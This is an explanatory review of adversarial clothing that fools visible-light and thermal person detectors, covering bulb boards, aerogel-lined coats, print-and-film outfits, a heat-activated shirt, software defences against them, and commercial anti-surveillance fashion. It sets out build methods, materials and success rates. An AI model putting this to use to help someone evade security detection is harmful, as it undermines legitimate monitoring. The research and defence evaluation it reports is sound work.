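A designer can change the temperature of parts of the garment with heaters or insulation, or change their emissivity with a material such as aluminium. Aluminium has an emissivity of around 0.05 and reflects most of the infrared radiation that falls on it. Some artists' silver-coated garments rely on the same effect. In a room at 20 °C, aluminium film on a 30 °C shirt would look only about half a degree warmer than the walls. Insulation can't make a surface colder than the surrounding air. Insulation and aluminium film can therefore darken part of the wearer to about the level of the background,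 but on a hot day neither produces much contrast.

### Light bulbs on a board

In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (2021), Zhu, Li and colleagues say they were the first to fool a thermal person detector with a physical object. They began by applying the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues to thermal images. The resulting pattern lowered YOLOv3's average precision by 74.6% in a digital test, but it was full of fine grey noise that they could not reproduce with real materials.

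They then started from something they could build. A thermal picture of a single small light bulb showed that its temperature fell away from the centre in a bell curve, so a board of $M$ bulbs should look like this to the camera:

$$P(x,y) = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{M} s\, e^{-\frac{(x-x_i)^2+(y-y_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the brightness of the board, and $s$ and $\sigma$ are the height and width of the bell curve (this $\sigma$ is not the constant in the radiation formula). The team measured the curve on a real bulb, so the program only had to choose the bulbs' positions $(x_i, y_i)$. That is 44 numbers for 22 bulbs, compared with 90,000 for an image of 300 by 300 pixels.

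In digital tests, 9 bulbs lowered the detector's average precision by 46%, 22 bulbs by 64% and 36 bulbs by 67%. A blank square lowered it by 30%. The team chose 22 bulbs and attached them to a 35-centimetre square of cardboard with magnets, which let them move the bulbs. The board cost less than 5 dollars and drew at most 22 watts.

In the physical test, people walked the same route three times, once with the bulb board, once with a blank board and once without a board. They stayed 3 to 15 metres from the camera and within 45 degrees of the front. Across 1,853 frames per condition, the bulb board lowered the detector's average precision by 34.5% and the blank board lowered it by 14.9%, so more than a third of the effect came from holding a board in front of the body.

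### Insulation in a pattern like a QR code

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, replaced the bulbs with a shirt that needs no power. They divided the cloth into small squares and either covered each one with insulation, which looks black in a thermal image, or left it bare. The resulting pattern resembles a QR code of 20 by 20 squares, repeated over the whole cloth so that some of it is always in the camera's view.

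The optimisation crops a random piece of the repeating pattern, bends it with a thin plate spline and pastes it onto people in thermal street photographs. To handle the on-off choice, it uses the same Gumbel-softmax trick that AdvCaT uses for palette colours. The loss is

$$L = L_{obj} + \lambda L_{black}$$

where $L_{obj}$ is the detector's objectness score and $L_{black}$ is the average probability that a square has insulation. The second term saves material and leaves more of the shirt able to breathe, but it made little difference. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 reduced the insulated share from 52% to 44%, and the drop in average precision went from 89.2% to 87.2%.

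The team compared cotton, polyester, two insulating tapes and aerogel, a very light solid full of tiny air pockets. Aerogel insulated well and stayed effective over time. A tailor sewed a shirt from cloth printed with the pattern, and the team stuck blocks of aerogel felt onto the black squares.

Five volunteers then turned on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 metres from a thermal camera, which gave 900 frames for each garment. The table shows how far each garment lowered YOLOv3's average precision.

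| Clothing | Digital test | Physical test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 4.0% |
| Insulated all over | 30.1% | 22.8% |
| Random pattern of insulation | 57.9% | 28.3% |
| Computed pattern of insulation | 87.7% | 64.6% |

Hiding the wearer's heat with a fully insulated shirt works poorly. The shirt makes the torso dark in the thermal image, but the head, hands and legs still give off heat, and the detector usually detects the person from those parts. The random pattern worked little better than full insulation on real people, so most of the computed shirt's effect came from the arrangement of its squares.

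The shirt worked best from the front and back and worst from the side. At 3 to 7 metres, with a detection threshold of 0.7, it hid a wearer facing the camera in more than 80% of frames. Its effect fell faster beyond 7 metres. A second shirt, with a pattern computed using four detectors, lowered average precision by 51.9% for Libra R-CNN but by only 16.2% for Deformable DETR, which uses a transformer.

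The paper puts the cost of a shirt at under 50 dollars and suggests that mass production is possible. But *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, reports that making the 2022 clothing took seven people 15 days and that the insulation on the outside looked strange.

### Insulation inside an ordinary coat

The design in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* uses only 36 squares of aerogel, each 6 centimetres wide and 6 millimetres thick. The squares are taped and sewn into a thin sun-protection coat and cannot be seen from outside, but the fabric over each one looks darker in a thermal image. The paper attributes this to infrared radiation passing through the cloth, though the cloth over a square also receives less body heat.

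As with AdvCaT, the team optimised the pattern on a three-dimensional model of a clothed person. They covered the model with real thermal photographs, because an ordinary model in greyscale would not look like a thermal image. They photographed the clothes by day and by night, indoors and outdoors, and the program switched between the four versions at random.

The program adjusts only the position and angle of each insulating square, or 108 numbers in all. It lowers the detector's highest score for any box that overlaps the wearer, and it spreads the squares out so that they don't overlap. In digital tests on YOLOv9, the success rate rose from 22.4% with 6 squares to 86.4% with 36, then fell to 83.7% with 60.

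For the physical test, the team again filmed volunteers turning on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 metres and sampled 2,000 images of each garment. The table shows how often YOLOv9 missed the wearer at a threshold of 0.7 and an IoU limit of 0.5.

| Clothing | Digital | Real, indoors | Real, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.7% | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| 36 squares in random places | 38.2% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
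| 36 squares in computed places | 86.4% | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The real coat's success rate was less than 10 points lower than in simulation, a far smaller drop than most printed clothing has. One likely reason is that its 36 large squares contain no fine detail or delicate colours that manufacturing could spoil. At 5 metres, the success rate stayed above 77% from every angle around the wearer.

Posture mattered more than weather. The success rate was 78.1% in sun, 75.8% under cloud and 74.6% in fog. A standing wearer with arms hanging down was hidden in 81.1% of images, but crossing the arms covered the squares on the chest and reduced this to 60.8%. A wearer sitting with crossed arms was hidden in 56.2%. The success rate also fell from 83.2% at the start to 77.8% after five hours of wear.

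Heat is a more basic limit, because above about 30 °C the aerogel squares come close to body temperature and the pattern fades from the thermal image. The team grouped its weather results by sun, cloud and fog, not by temperature, so they don't show how much less effective the coat is on a hot day.

On real clothes, a pattern computed on YOLOv9 alone hid the wearer from YOLOv8 in 50.1% of images and from DINO, a transformer detector, in 18.6%. Computing the pattern on three detectors together raised these rates to 68.3% and 57.3%.

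### Detectors that use both kinds of image

A coat that looks ordinary to people also looks ordinary to a colour camera, so a person detector running on the colour image will find the wearer as usual. Some systems therefore pair a colour camera with a thermal one. The software that handles both images is known as an RGB-T detector, and there are four common designs:

- **Early fusion** stacks the colour and thermal images together before the network processes them.
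- **Middle fusion** processes each image separately at first, then merges the features.
- **Late fusion** runs two complete detectors and combines their boxes and scores.
- **Independent detectors** run side by side, with no merging at all.

If an alarm goes off whenever either of two independent detectors finds a person, a shirt that always fools the colour detector won't prevent the alarm as long as the thermal detector still finds the wearer. Fused detectors, which combine both images, can also rely on the undisturbed image, although how well they do so depends on their training.

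Earlier attempts to fool both visible-light and thermal cameras included flat patches, which worked only from near the front. Another attempt covered a printed pattern on clothing with a transparent, low-emissivity film, but the film let through 30% less light, which dulled the print.

### Printed fabric and aluminium film side by side

The 2026 outfit of Zhu and colleagues avoids the dulling because each square of the shirt and trousers is either printed fabric or aluminium film, never both. The program represents square $i$ by four numbers, red, green, blue and thermal brightness:

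$$X_i = p_i\,[r_i, g_i, b_i, t_{body}] + (1 - p_i)\,[r_{film}, g_{film}, b_{film}, t_{film}]$$

If $p_i$ is 1, the square is fabric, and the program can choose any printed colour, but the wearer's body determines the thermal brightness. If $p_i$ is 0, the square is film, and the material determines both the colour and the thermal brightness. Each square of film used against the thermal camera therefore leaves one less square of print to use against the colour camera.

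The colours can vary smoothly but $p_i$ cannot, which makes the two hard to optimise together. If $p_i$ could take values between 0 and 1 and were rounded at the end, the program would optimise the colours for mixtures that rounding removes. A square with a value of 0.6 would look 60% red and 40% silver to the detector, and the program would adjust the red to suit that mixture. After rounding, the square would be plain red and the neighbouring colours would no longer fit it.

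Zhu's team makes both kinds of adjustment in each step. The program picks about 70% of the squares at random, rounds each to fabric or film, and adjusts only their colours. For the other 30%, it keeps the colours fixed and adjusts $p_i$ as a continuous number. The selection changes at each step, so each square gets both treatments many times, and colours are always adjusted while most of the squares are physically possible.

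Across the team's five digital tests, this raised average success from 66% with simple rounding to 99.6%. On the same problem, the Gumbel-softmax trick averaged 57% and its straight-through version, which AdvTiles uses, averaged 93%, so an existing method could already provide most of the gain over simple rounding.

A tailor made the clothes from printed fabric marked with an X wherever film belonged, then pasted on film 0.1 millimetres thick. Five volunteers took part in the physical test, appearing in groups of two to four in 116 videos. Some wore the computed outfit. Others wore ordinary clothes, wore a random arrangement of print and film, or held an earlier patch designed for both sensors. The table shows how often each detector missed the wearer, at a threshold of 0.6 and an IoU limit of 0.5.

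| Clothing | Early fusion | Middle fusion | Late fusion | YOLOv11, colour | YOLOv11, thermal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.2% | 19.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| Random print and film | 15.6% | 21.5% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Earlier patch | 33.4% | 33.3% | 27.6% | 21.0% | 22.2% | 27.5% |
| Computed outfit | 73.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% | 61.2% | 64.4% | 71.0% |

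The paper's overall averages, 99.6% in digital tests and 71.0% in physical tests, match its detailed results. The random outfit did no better than ordinary clothes, so silver squares alone don't fool these detectors.

The average is harder to interpret because it counts the colour and thermal versions of YOLOv11 separately. A person facing both at once is hidden only when both fail in the same frame. If their failures were independent, that would happen in about 39% of frames (0.612 × 0.644), but the true figure could be anywhere from 26% to 61%, depending on how the failures are related.

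The next table gives digital success rates for patterns computed on one detector design and tested on others. The last two columns show results for detectors that the team did not use to compute any pattern.

| Pattern computed on | Early fusion | Late fusion | YOLOv11 pair | AR-CNN (middle fusion) | Deformable DETR pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 100.0% | 11.2% | 1.0% | 67.8% | 48.6% |
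| Middle fusion | 81.8% | 39.0% | 0.4% | 64.4% | 70.6% |
| Late fusion | 92.8% | 99.8% | 0.8% | 71.2% | 91.8% |
| YOLOv11 pair | 61.0% | 38.2% | 98.4% | 42.0% | 70.4% |
| All four together | 99.8% | 99.4% | 96.2% | 76.4% | 99.0% |

Patterns computed on a fused detector hid the figure from the YOLOv11 pair in at most 1% of images. Evidently a pattern can confuse a network that merges the two images without making the person hard to find in both. Patterns optimised on all four designs together didn't have this weakness, and they also gave the best results on AR-CNN and the Deformable DETR pair.

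### A black shirt that changes when heated

Patterned clothes are conspicuous all day, even if the wearer needs them for only a few minutes. Long, Jiang and colleagues designed a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on a heater. They described it in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, released in November 2025 and presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026.

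The shirt has four layers. The outermost is a coating of tiny capsules that hold a dye, a developer and a solvent. While the solvent is solid, the dye and developer stay joined and look black. At about 30 °C the solvent melts, the dye separates from the developer, and the coating turns nearly transparent. Beneath it are the printed pattern, a silicone heating pad about a millimetre thick, and the fabric. A power bank and a small temperature controller run the pad.

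The pad also produces the thermal pattern, because the thermal camera records the irregular shape of its warm area. The program chooses this shape first, by changing the corners of a polygon and keeping the versions that best fool a thermal detector. It then computes a colour pattern to fill the shape, randomly varying the angle, brightness, blur and size as usual.

The pattern begins to appear after 30 seconds of heating and is complete after 50. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, the wearer covers 70 metres in those 50 seconds, so they need to know about the camera well in advance.

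The abstract claims a success rate above 80% in real surveillance settings. The main text supports this with example pictures from a room, an elevator, a shopping mall and a street, in which the detectors miss the wearer but find people nearby. It does not count the frames. The digital results are more specific, and much better for thermal images than for colour ones:

| Detector | Colour images | Thermal images |
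|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 54.4% | 85.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 49.9% | 88.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.8% | 83.3% |
| DETR | 38.4% | 80.2% |

These figures are the share of people the detector found without the patch but missed with it, at a threshold of 0.5. The claimed 80% fits the thermal column, but on colour images the pattern failed about half the time or more, so a pair of independent detectors would usually still find the wearer. The colour pattern beat Thys and colleagues' 2019 pattern, which scored 34.6% on YOLOv3 in the same test.

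The shirt has a single patch on the front, and Long and colleagues report that it works within 35 degrees and up to 30 metres. Beyond 30 metres, the colour pattern is too small and blurred to help, but the thermal pattern still works. For these limits too, they give example pictures rather than success rates.

The coating starts to clear at 28 °C, so hot weather could reveal the pattern before the wearer intends. To turn black again, it must cool to about 3 degrees below the temperature at which it cleared, which delays the return to a plain shirt. The team says it can adjust the switching temperature by changing the solvent, but a higher temperature would require more heating.

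Power may be the hardest limit. The pads can use up to 0.4 watts per square centimetre, and the shirt's patch can measure up to 50 by 50 centimetres. Even a 1,000-square-centimetre pad, less than half that size, would draw 400 watts at full power. Ordinary power banks supply far less, so the shirt must run the pads well below their maximum or heat a smaller area. The main text gives no battery life.

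## Defences and how clothing fares against them

Camera operators can use a thermal camera to double-check anyone wearing printed adversarial clothing, but most published defences change only the software. Some alter the image before it reaches the detector, and others alter the detector itself. Researchers designed nearly all of these defences to stop a printed square, and patterns that cover the whole body have defeated most of them.

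### Four kinds of defence

The most direct defence finds the suspicious pattern in the camera image and masks it before the image reaches the detector, so it can be used with any detector. *Segment and Complete* (2021) trains a network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. A second step extends an incomplete mark to the patch's full shape, and is guaranteed to cover the whole patch if the first mark has no more than a set number of wrong pixels. Jedi masks areas with high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict from one another, and paints over them. Both methods depend on the pattern standing out from its surroundings and on the person being recognisable without it.

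Other defences try to reduce a patch's effect without locating its edges. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ and tones down the areas with the sharpest differences. It assumes that a computed pattern has sharper detail than the things people normally wear and carry. Feature norm clipping (FNC) works inside the detector, where it caps the unusually large values that patches tend to produce in the network's internal layers.

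A third approach, adversarial training, changes the detector's weights by training it on attacked images:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \left[ \max_{\delta} \; L(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y) \right]$$

Here $x$ is a training photograph, $y$ is the set of correct boxes for it, and $f_\theta$ is the detector with weights $\theta$. The inner step finds the change $\delta$ to the photograph that causes the largest error $L$, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The method relies on real attacks resembling the ones in training. Most such training lets $\delta$ alter every pixel by a tiny amount, typically 4 levels out of 255, which is not a change a shirt can produce.

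The fourth approach is to train the detector to report the pattern itself. In *Adversarial YOLO*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) gave YOLOv2 an extra object type called "patch", which increases the output for each box from 25 numbers to 26 in a detector with 20 object types. They computed 200 patches with the 2019 method, trained on 160 and tested on the other 40. Patches computed against each detector lowered ordinary YOLOv2's average precision for people from 88.1% to 33.9%, but the new version's only from 86.9% to 80.3%. The new version also detected patches it had not been trained on with an average precision of 83.9%, so an operator could set an alarm to respond to the patch as well as the person. However, all 200 patches came from one method, so the test doesn't show whether the detector would recognise a different style of pattern.

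All of these defences are much weaker against a designer who knows about them, because the designer can include the defence in the optimisation. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) describes an early case. The team trained a program to spot patches, then added a term to the attack's loss that rewarded patches the program missed. The new patches evaded the program and fooled the object detector about as well as the earlier ones had.

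Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, retested ten older defences on Faster R-CNN with adaptive attacks. Against the 2019 patch, the undefended detector had an average precision of 37.3%. Jedi raised it to 64.4%, the best result, while the "patch" object type reached only 39.0% and LGS lowered it to 24.1%. Against the 2022 texture and AdvCaT, none of the ten kept average precision above 6%. These figures count only boxes labelled as people, so a detector gets no credit for reporting the clothing as a "patch".

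### Why small patches are easier to stop

A typical test patch has sides one-fifth as long as the diagonal of the person's bounding box. On a person 100 pixels wide and 300 tall, that is 63 pixels, so the patch covers 13% of the box. A program can mask the patch and leave the head, arms and legs visible to the detector. A patterned shirt and trousers cover most of the body. If the program misses the clothes, the pattern reaches the detector intact, and if it masks them, little of the person remains visible.

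Digital tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that masking can itself hide people. They rendered a person in randomly textured clothing, which had little effect on undefended Faster R-CNN (average precision 88.5%). With *Segment and Complete* in front of the detector, average precision fell to 48.5%. Most likely, the defence treated the loud clothing as a patch and removed it, along with much of the person.

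The same team tested FNC, which makes no explicit assumption about patch size, by pasting patches of increasing size onto the Inria pedestrian photographs. At the usual size, the defended detector kept an average precision above 53% against every patch, compared with 37.3% without the defence. Patches computed without knowledge of FNC left average precision above 60% at every size. Patches computed against FNC quickly became more effective as they grew, and at one and a half times the usual width (95 pixels on the same person), the defence no longer made a significant difference.

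The team tested different sizes against only this defence. A board that large is awkward to carry, but clothing covers even more of the body without looking odd, so they then tested clothing against a range of defences.

### One outfit against nine defences

Zhang and colleagues chose nine defences: five that alter the image, two that filter the detector's internal numbers, adversarial training, and a computed border placed around the image. They designed the clothes on the three-dimensional model from the AdvCaT project but dropped the camouflage, so the program could choose each pixel of the texture freely apart from a smoothness term. At each step the program shifted the texture by a random amount, up to a tenth of its size, because the same shirt sits differently on different people.

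They made four sets of clothes. Three had patterns computed on a different version of Faster R-CNN each (undefended, adversarially trained, or protected by FNC), and the fourth had a pattern computed on all three versions together. The table shows how often each detector missed the wearer in the turning test, with a detection threshold and an IoU limit of 0.5.

| Defence on Faster R-CNN | What it does | Clothes computed on the undefended detector | Clothes computed on three detectors |
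|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on altered images | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | Masks busy areas | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| UDF | Adds a computed border | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | Tones down sharp detail | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | Paints over high-entropy areas | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE | Clips unusual features | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| *Segment and Complete* | Masks marked patches | 96.1% | 96.1% |
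| NAPGuard | Detects patches with a trained network | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | Caps large features | 95.3% | 98.4% |

The last column is the paper's main result. The abstract gives success rates of 96.06% on the undefended detector, probably a slip for the 96.09% in the results, and "over 64.84%" on the nine defended ones. The 64.84% is the lowest of the nine rates, which average 86%. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/128, so each apparently comes from 128 frames. If the frames were independent, the true rate behind the 64.84% could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 73%.

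The program had used only two of the nine defences, adversarial training and FNC, so the results on the other seven test transfer. Two of these, *Segment and Complete* and NAPGuard, gave exactly the same rates as no defence for all four sets of clothes. Both depend on recognising patches, and they apparently never treated the cloth as one.

The third column is more relevant to someone who buys a garment with a published pattern, since its designers probably computed the pattern on an ordinary detector. Such clothes hid the wearer from the undefended detector in 96.1% of frames but from the adversarially trained one in only 5.5%, even though that detector had never been trained on clothing patterns. Clothes with a pattern computed on the adversarially trained detector hid the wearer from it in 76.6% of frames, from the undefended detector in 68.0% and from FNC in 46.9%. Computing the pattern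 on all three versions avoided most of this loss.

The results apply to a person 4 metres away. From directly in front, the outfit succeeded in more than 80% of frames whatever the defence. For other distances, the paper reports only that success stayed above 20% against every defence, so some defences may have worked fairly well. LGS and the computed border improved most clearly beyond 6 metres. The team did not film ordinary clothes with the defences on, so the physical test has no control.

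### Training on larger attacks

Li, Zhu and colleagues also tried training on larger patches instead of small ones, but this made the detector worse. When they doubled the width of the training patches, average precision fell from 50.8% to 24.6% against the 2022 texture and from 78.3% to 63.4% against the 2019 patch. They guess that a large patch can destroy nearly all the information about the person, leaving the detector little to learn from.

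PBCAT trains a detector on images altered in two ways. It picks a random place on a person, divides a patch there into 64 small squares, and alters only the half to which the detector is most sensitive. It also adds faint noise to the whole image, changing pixel values by no more than 4 levels out of 255. The patch prepares the detector for strong local patterns, and the noise covers large areas without hiding the person. Half of the people in the training images get no patch, so that the detector still learns to find people in ordinary clothes.

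Both parts were necessary. Training with the patch alone gave the detector an average precision of only 1.6% against the 2022 clothing texture. Adding the noise raised this to 24.9%, and choosing the squares by sensitivity raised it to about 60%, although the training never included clothing patterns. The defence was much weaker on DN-DETR, a transformer detector, which reached only 16.8% against the same texture.

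### Filtering the image by level of detail

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, combined adversarial training with a new filter that finds and blurs adversarial patterns. They found that the 2019 patch and the 2022 texture both contain much stronger contrasts than ordinary photographs, in fine detail and in coarser shapes, so the filter blurs areas with such contrasts.

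The filter turns the image grey and divides it into blocks of two by two pixels. With $a$ and $b$ in the upper row of a block and $c$ and $d$ in the lower row, it calculates

$$D^h = \tfrac{1}{2}(b + d - a - c), \qquad D^v = \tfrac{1}{2}(c + d - a - b), \qquad D^d = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + d - b - c)$$

and combines them into one measure of contrast, $F = \sqrt{(D^h)^2 + (D^v)^2 + (D^d)^2}$. The three terms measure differences from left to right, from top to bottom and along the diagonals. If a block holds a tiny chequerboard of 0.8 and 0.2, on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1, $D^d$ is 0.6, the other two are zero, and $F$ is 0.6. If it shows gentle shading, with 0.50 on the left and 0.52 on the right, $F$ is only 0.02.

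The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It averages $F$ over neighbouring blocks and marks those where the result exceeds 0.17.
2. It replaces each block with a single value, half the sum of its four pixels, which gives a picture of half the size. It repeats the calculation on that picture and then once more, so that it also examines blocks 4 and 8 pixels wide. The threshold doubles each time because the values do too.
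3. It blurs every marked area in the original image.
4. It runs the detector on four versions of the image, one unfiltered and the others filtered at one, two and three levels, and merges the boxes.

The last step protects people who are far away. A distant person may be only a few pixels wide, so a filter that examines coarse shapes could blur the whole figure.

A designer could get past the filter by using a low-contrast pattern, so the team runs the filtered images through a detector adversarially trained with faint noise. They justify this combination by proving that a pattern which changes no pixel by more than $\epsilon$ has at most $2^i\epsilon$ of contrast at level $i$. However, the argument also requires that a low-contrast pattern change each pixel only slightly, which isn't always true. For example, a large area of flat colour has no contrast inside it at any of the three levels,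 however different it is from the shirt it replaces.

The next table gives average precision for Faster R-CNN under digital attacks designed with knowledge of each defence. Higher figures mean a better defence.

| Defence | No attack | 2019 patch | T-shirt pattern of Xu and colleagues | 2022 texture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.0% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Filter only | 96.3% | 58.8% | 60.2% | 15.9% | 4.7% |
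| Adversarial training only | 96.0% | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Filter and adversarial training | 96.1% | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | – | 60.2% | 56.4% |

The combination is much stronger than either part alone, especially against the 2022 texture. As the gap in the proof would suggest, the filter adds least against AdvCaT, whose broad areas of a few muted colours give it little contrast.

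Zhang, Chang and colleagues report that their method beats earlier defences by 21.7 percentage points, averaged over the four attacks. Their comparison leaves out PBCAT, although four of them also worked on it. Over the three attacks that both papers tested, their method averages 70.9% and PBCAT 64.7%, so its lead over PBCAT is about 6 points.

The team tried three adaptive attacks. The first traced each pixel's effect through both the filter and the detector, the second added a contrast penalty to the loss, and the third kept all pixel values within a band 0.17 wide, so that the filter would not mark the pattern. The third attack lowered average precision on the 2019 patch to 58.8% against the filter alone. The second was the strongest against the combination, and left average precision at 88.0%.

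These tests may still be too easy. The team says it chose its clothing patterns because no unconstrained texture attack exists, but the 2025 outfit came from one. In the 2025 digital tests, that attack lowered an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN to 6.0%, below the 29.1% and 39.6% in the table. The team doesn't report how its new defence performs against that attack.

To test real clothes, the team reused the original videos of the 2022 and 2023 garments. The garments' designers had computed both patterns on undefended detectors, so this was not an adaptive attack. Without a defence, average precision was 0.2% on the 2022 garment and 5.9% on the 2023 one, AdvCaT. With adversarial training and the filter combined, it was 100% on both. Adversarial training alone reached 99.0% and 100%, while the filter alone reached 85.9% and 19.0%. The physical test is therefore good evidence for adversarial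 training but provides little evidence about the filter.

The defence barely reduces accuracy on ordinary pedestrian photographs. On COCO, with all types of object and stricter scoring, mean average precision fell from 0.374 to 0.349. It has a larger effect on speed. On a single graphics card, the filter raised Faster R-CNN's time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds, or about 18 frames per second, which is too slow to process every frame from one camera running at 25. A version that runs the detector only once takes 23.3 milliseconds, but its average precision against the 2019 patch is 78.9% instead of 88.0%.

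Adversarial training reduces some detectors' accuracy more than others'. The adversarially trained YOLOv8 reached an average precision of only 66.3% on ordinary pedestrian photographs, and adding the filter lowered it to 64.7%. An operator would probably not accept a detector that misses so many people in ordinary clothes to catch the few who wear adversarial ones.

### Retraining on a known garment

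When someone publishes or sells an adversarial garment, the people who run detectors can get it too. They can photograph someone wearing it, draw the correct box around the wearer and add the pictures to the training set. No published study seems to have tested this with a real garment. The closest experiments use patches pasted into images.

Ji and colleagues retrained YOLOv2 three times, each time on patches computed against the previous version, and then attacked each version with new patches. Average precision under attack rose from 33.9% for the original detector to 58.6% after the first round, then changed little (56.4% after the second and 61.7% after the third). The retrained detector remained vulnerable to new patches. Each retraining took four graphics cards four days, while computing a new patch took one card one day.

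In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), Bayer, Becker and colleagues ran the same cycle of attack and retraining for five rounds on YOLOv10, a much newer detector. In each round they computed new patches against the latest detector, then retrained it with patches pasted onto a quarter of the people in the training images. Every retrained detector was more resistant to the first generation of patches than the original, but later generations of patches were more effective on average.

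The results depended on how the defender chose the training patches. With only one new patch per round, attacks lowered average precision by about 0.10 more than plain grey squares did, from 0.52, and the later detectors were hardly better than the earlier ones. With three new patches per round and the old ones discarded, each detector did worse on the previous generation of patches than its predecessor had. Keeping all the old patches in the training set prevented this. Average precision on unaltered images stayed within about 0.01 of the original. The team still concludes that adversarial training alone is not enough.

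An operator who retrains a detector on one garment should expect it to detect people wearing that garment, though folds, angles and distances may make the real garment harder to handle than a square patch pasted into an image. The filmed tests support this, since the adversarially trained detector usually found people even in clothes it had never been trained on. The operator should also keep pictures of older garments in the training set, or the detector may become vulnerable to them again. These measures may not stop the next pattern, and some artists release new patterns for new detectors. But the owner of a printed shirt needs a new one each time the detector is retrained to recognise the old print.

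## Anti-surveillance fashion and the evidence for it

Most clothing sold to defeat cameras comes from artists and small companies, not from the research groups that publish tests of such clothing. Artists began this work around 2010, years before anyone printed a computed pattern to fool a person detector. Their projects target face detection and recognition software, person detectors, and thermal cameras.

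Press coverage often confuses face recognition with person detection. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* opens with the claim that the right garment can make its wearer invisible to face recognition, although much of the clothing on sale targets person detectors.

| Project | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| CV Dazzle | Face detection | Makeup and hairstyles |
| HyperFace, Urban Privacy | Face detection | Prints full of false faces |
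| Stealth Wear | Thermal cameras | Silver-plated fabric |
| Cap_able's Manifesto Collection | Person detection | Patterned clothes that software may take for animals |
| Digital Camouflage | Person detection | Printed shirt |
| noRecognition | Person detection, face detection and face recognition | Computed prints |

### Makeup and false faces

The American artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle in 2010 as his master's thesis at New York University. He wanted a camouflage that people could see through but machines could not, and he calls it the first documented camouflage to successfully attack a computer vision algorithm.

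Viola–Jones, the usual face detector of the time, compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. In most photographs of faces, the eyes are darker than the cheeks and the bridge of the nose. The program slid a window across the picture, tested it in stages, and rejected it as soon as it failed one. Suppose one comparison requires the cheeks to be at least 0.1 brighter than the eyes, on a scale from 0 to 1. A face with cheeks at 0.60 and eyes at 0.35 passes. If dark paint lowers the cheeks to 0.30, the difference is −0.05 and the comparison fails. Each stage combined several comparisons, so the makeup had to upset more than one. The looks therefore used large asymmetric shapes and hair that fell across the face.

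Newer face detectors are neural networks that learn many more cues from large collections of photographs. Harvey now warns that the CV Dazzle looks no longer work, according to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*. In 2020 he designed two new looks for an exhibition, meant to break face recognition that uses neural networks, but his summary gives no success rate for them. Other people took up the method as protest, including the Dazzle Club, which started in London after tests of face recognition at King's Cross.

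Harvey's HyperFace, from 2017, takes the opposite approach, with a print full of shapes that a face detector would classify as faces. The design group Hyphen-Labs showed it in a project at the Sundance Film Festival. According to SourceSecurity, one pattern contained more than 1,200 possible faces. The fashion label Urban Privacy also prints false faces on its clothes. The article *השיטה שהופכת אנשים ל"בלתי נראים" למצלמות מעקב*, from the Israeli news site Srugim, instead says that patterns sold by Urban Privacy and Cap_able may make software mistake people for animals or objects. It also warns that the results vary with the camera, the light and the angle.

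Clothing printed with false faces leaves the wearer's own face visible. A program that checks every face it finds will also check the wearer's, and it can discard the false ones because they match nobody. The print should help only if the software can handle a limited number of faces, or if a false face causes it to miss the real one.

### Silver cloth and infrared glasses

Harvey's Stealth Wear uses silver-plated fabric that reflects thermal radiation to help the wearer avoid thermal cameras overhead. He took the idea from traditional Islamic dress, in which a garment can separate man from God, and applied it to separating people from drones. KCUR (2013) lists hoodies, cloaks, hijabs and burqas in the collection and reports that Harvey sold only one scarf. His next product, an $85 pouch that blocks a phone's signals, sold out its first edition. Statewatch cites a similar military fabric,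 a camouflage material with metallised fibres sold by the German firm Blücher Systems, which claims that it prevents the wearer from being detected as a human being.

The physics is sound, since silver, like the aluminium film in the 2026 research outfit, has a low emissivity. But a garment that hides heat may not hide its wearer from a detector. The fully insulated shirt that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2022 did little to prevent detection, because the detector could still use the wearer's head, hands and legs. A long hooded cloak covers much more, but Harvey's summary includes no test with a detector.

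Other products use or block near-infrared light, which people cannot see but many cameras can detect. Some phones use it to light the owner's face for face recognition. According to *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases*, the technology news site *404 Media* tested glasses from the optician Zenni whose lenses reflect this light, and found that an iPhone would not unlock for the wearer. An ordinary daylight photograph still showed a face that anyone could search for in a database. Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* had a similar result with another brand, Reflectacles, which defeated face recognition on an iPhone and a Windows computer but did not stop a home security camera from reporting a human.

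404 Media's *The State of Anti-Surveillance Design* argues that the most effective gear for hiding a face might be clothing people already own.

### Cap_able and Digital Camouflage

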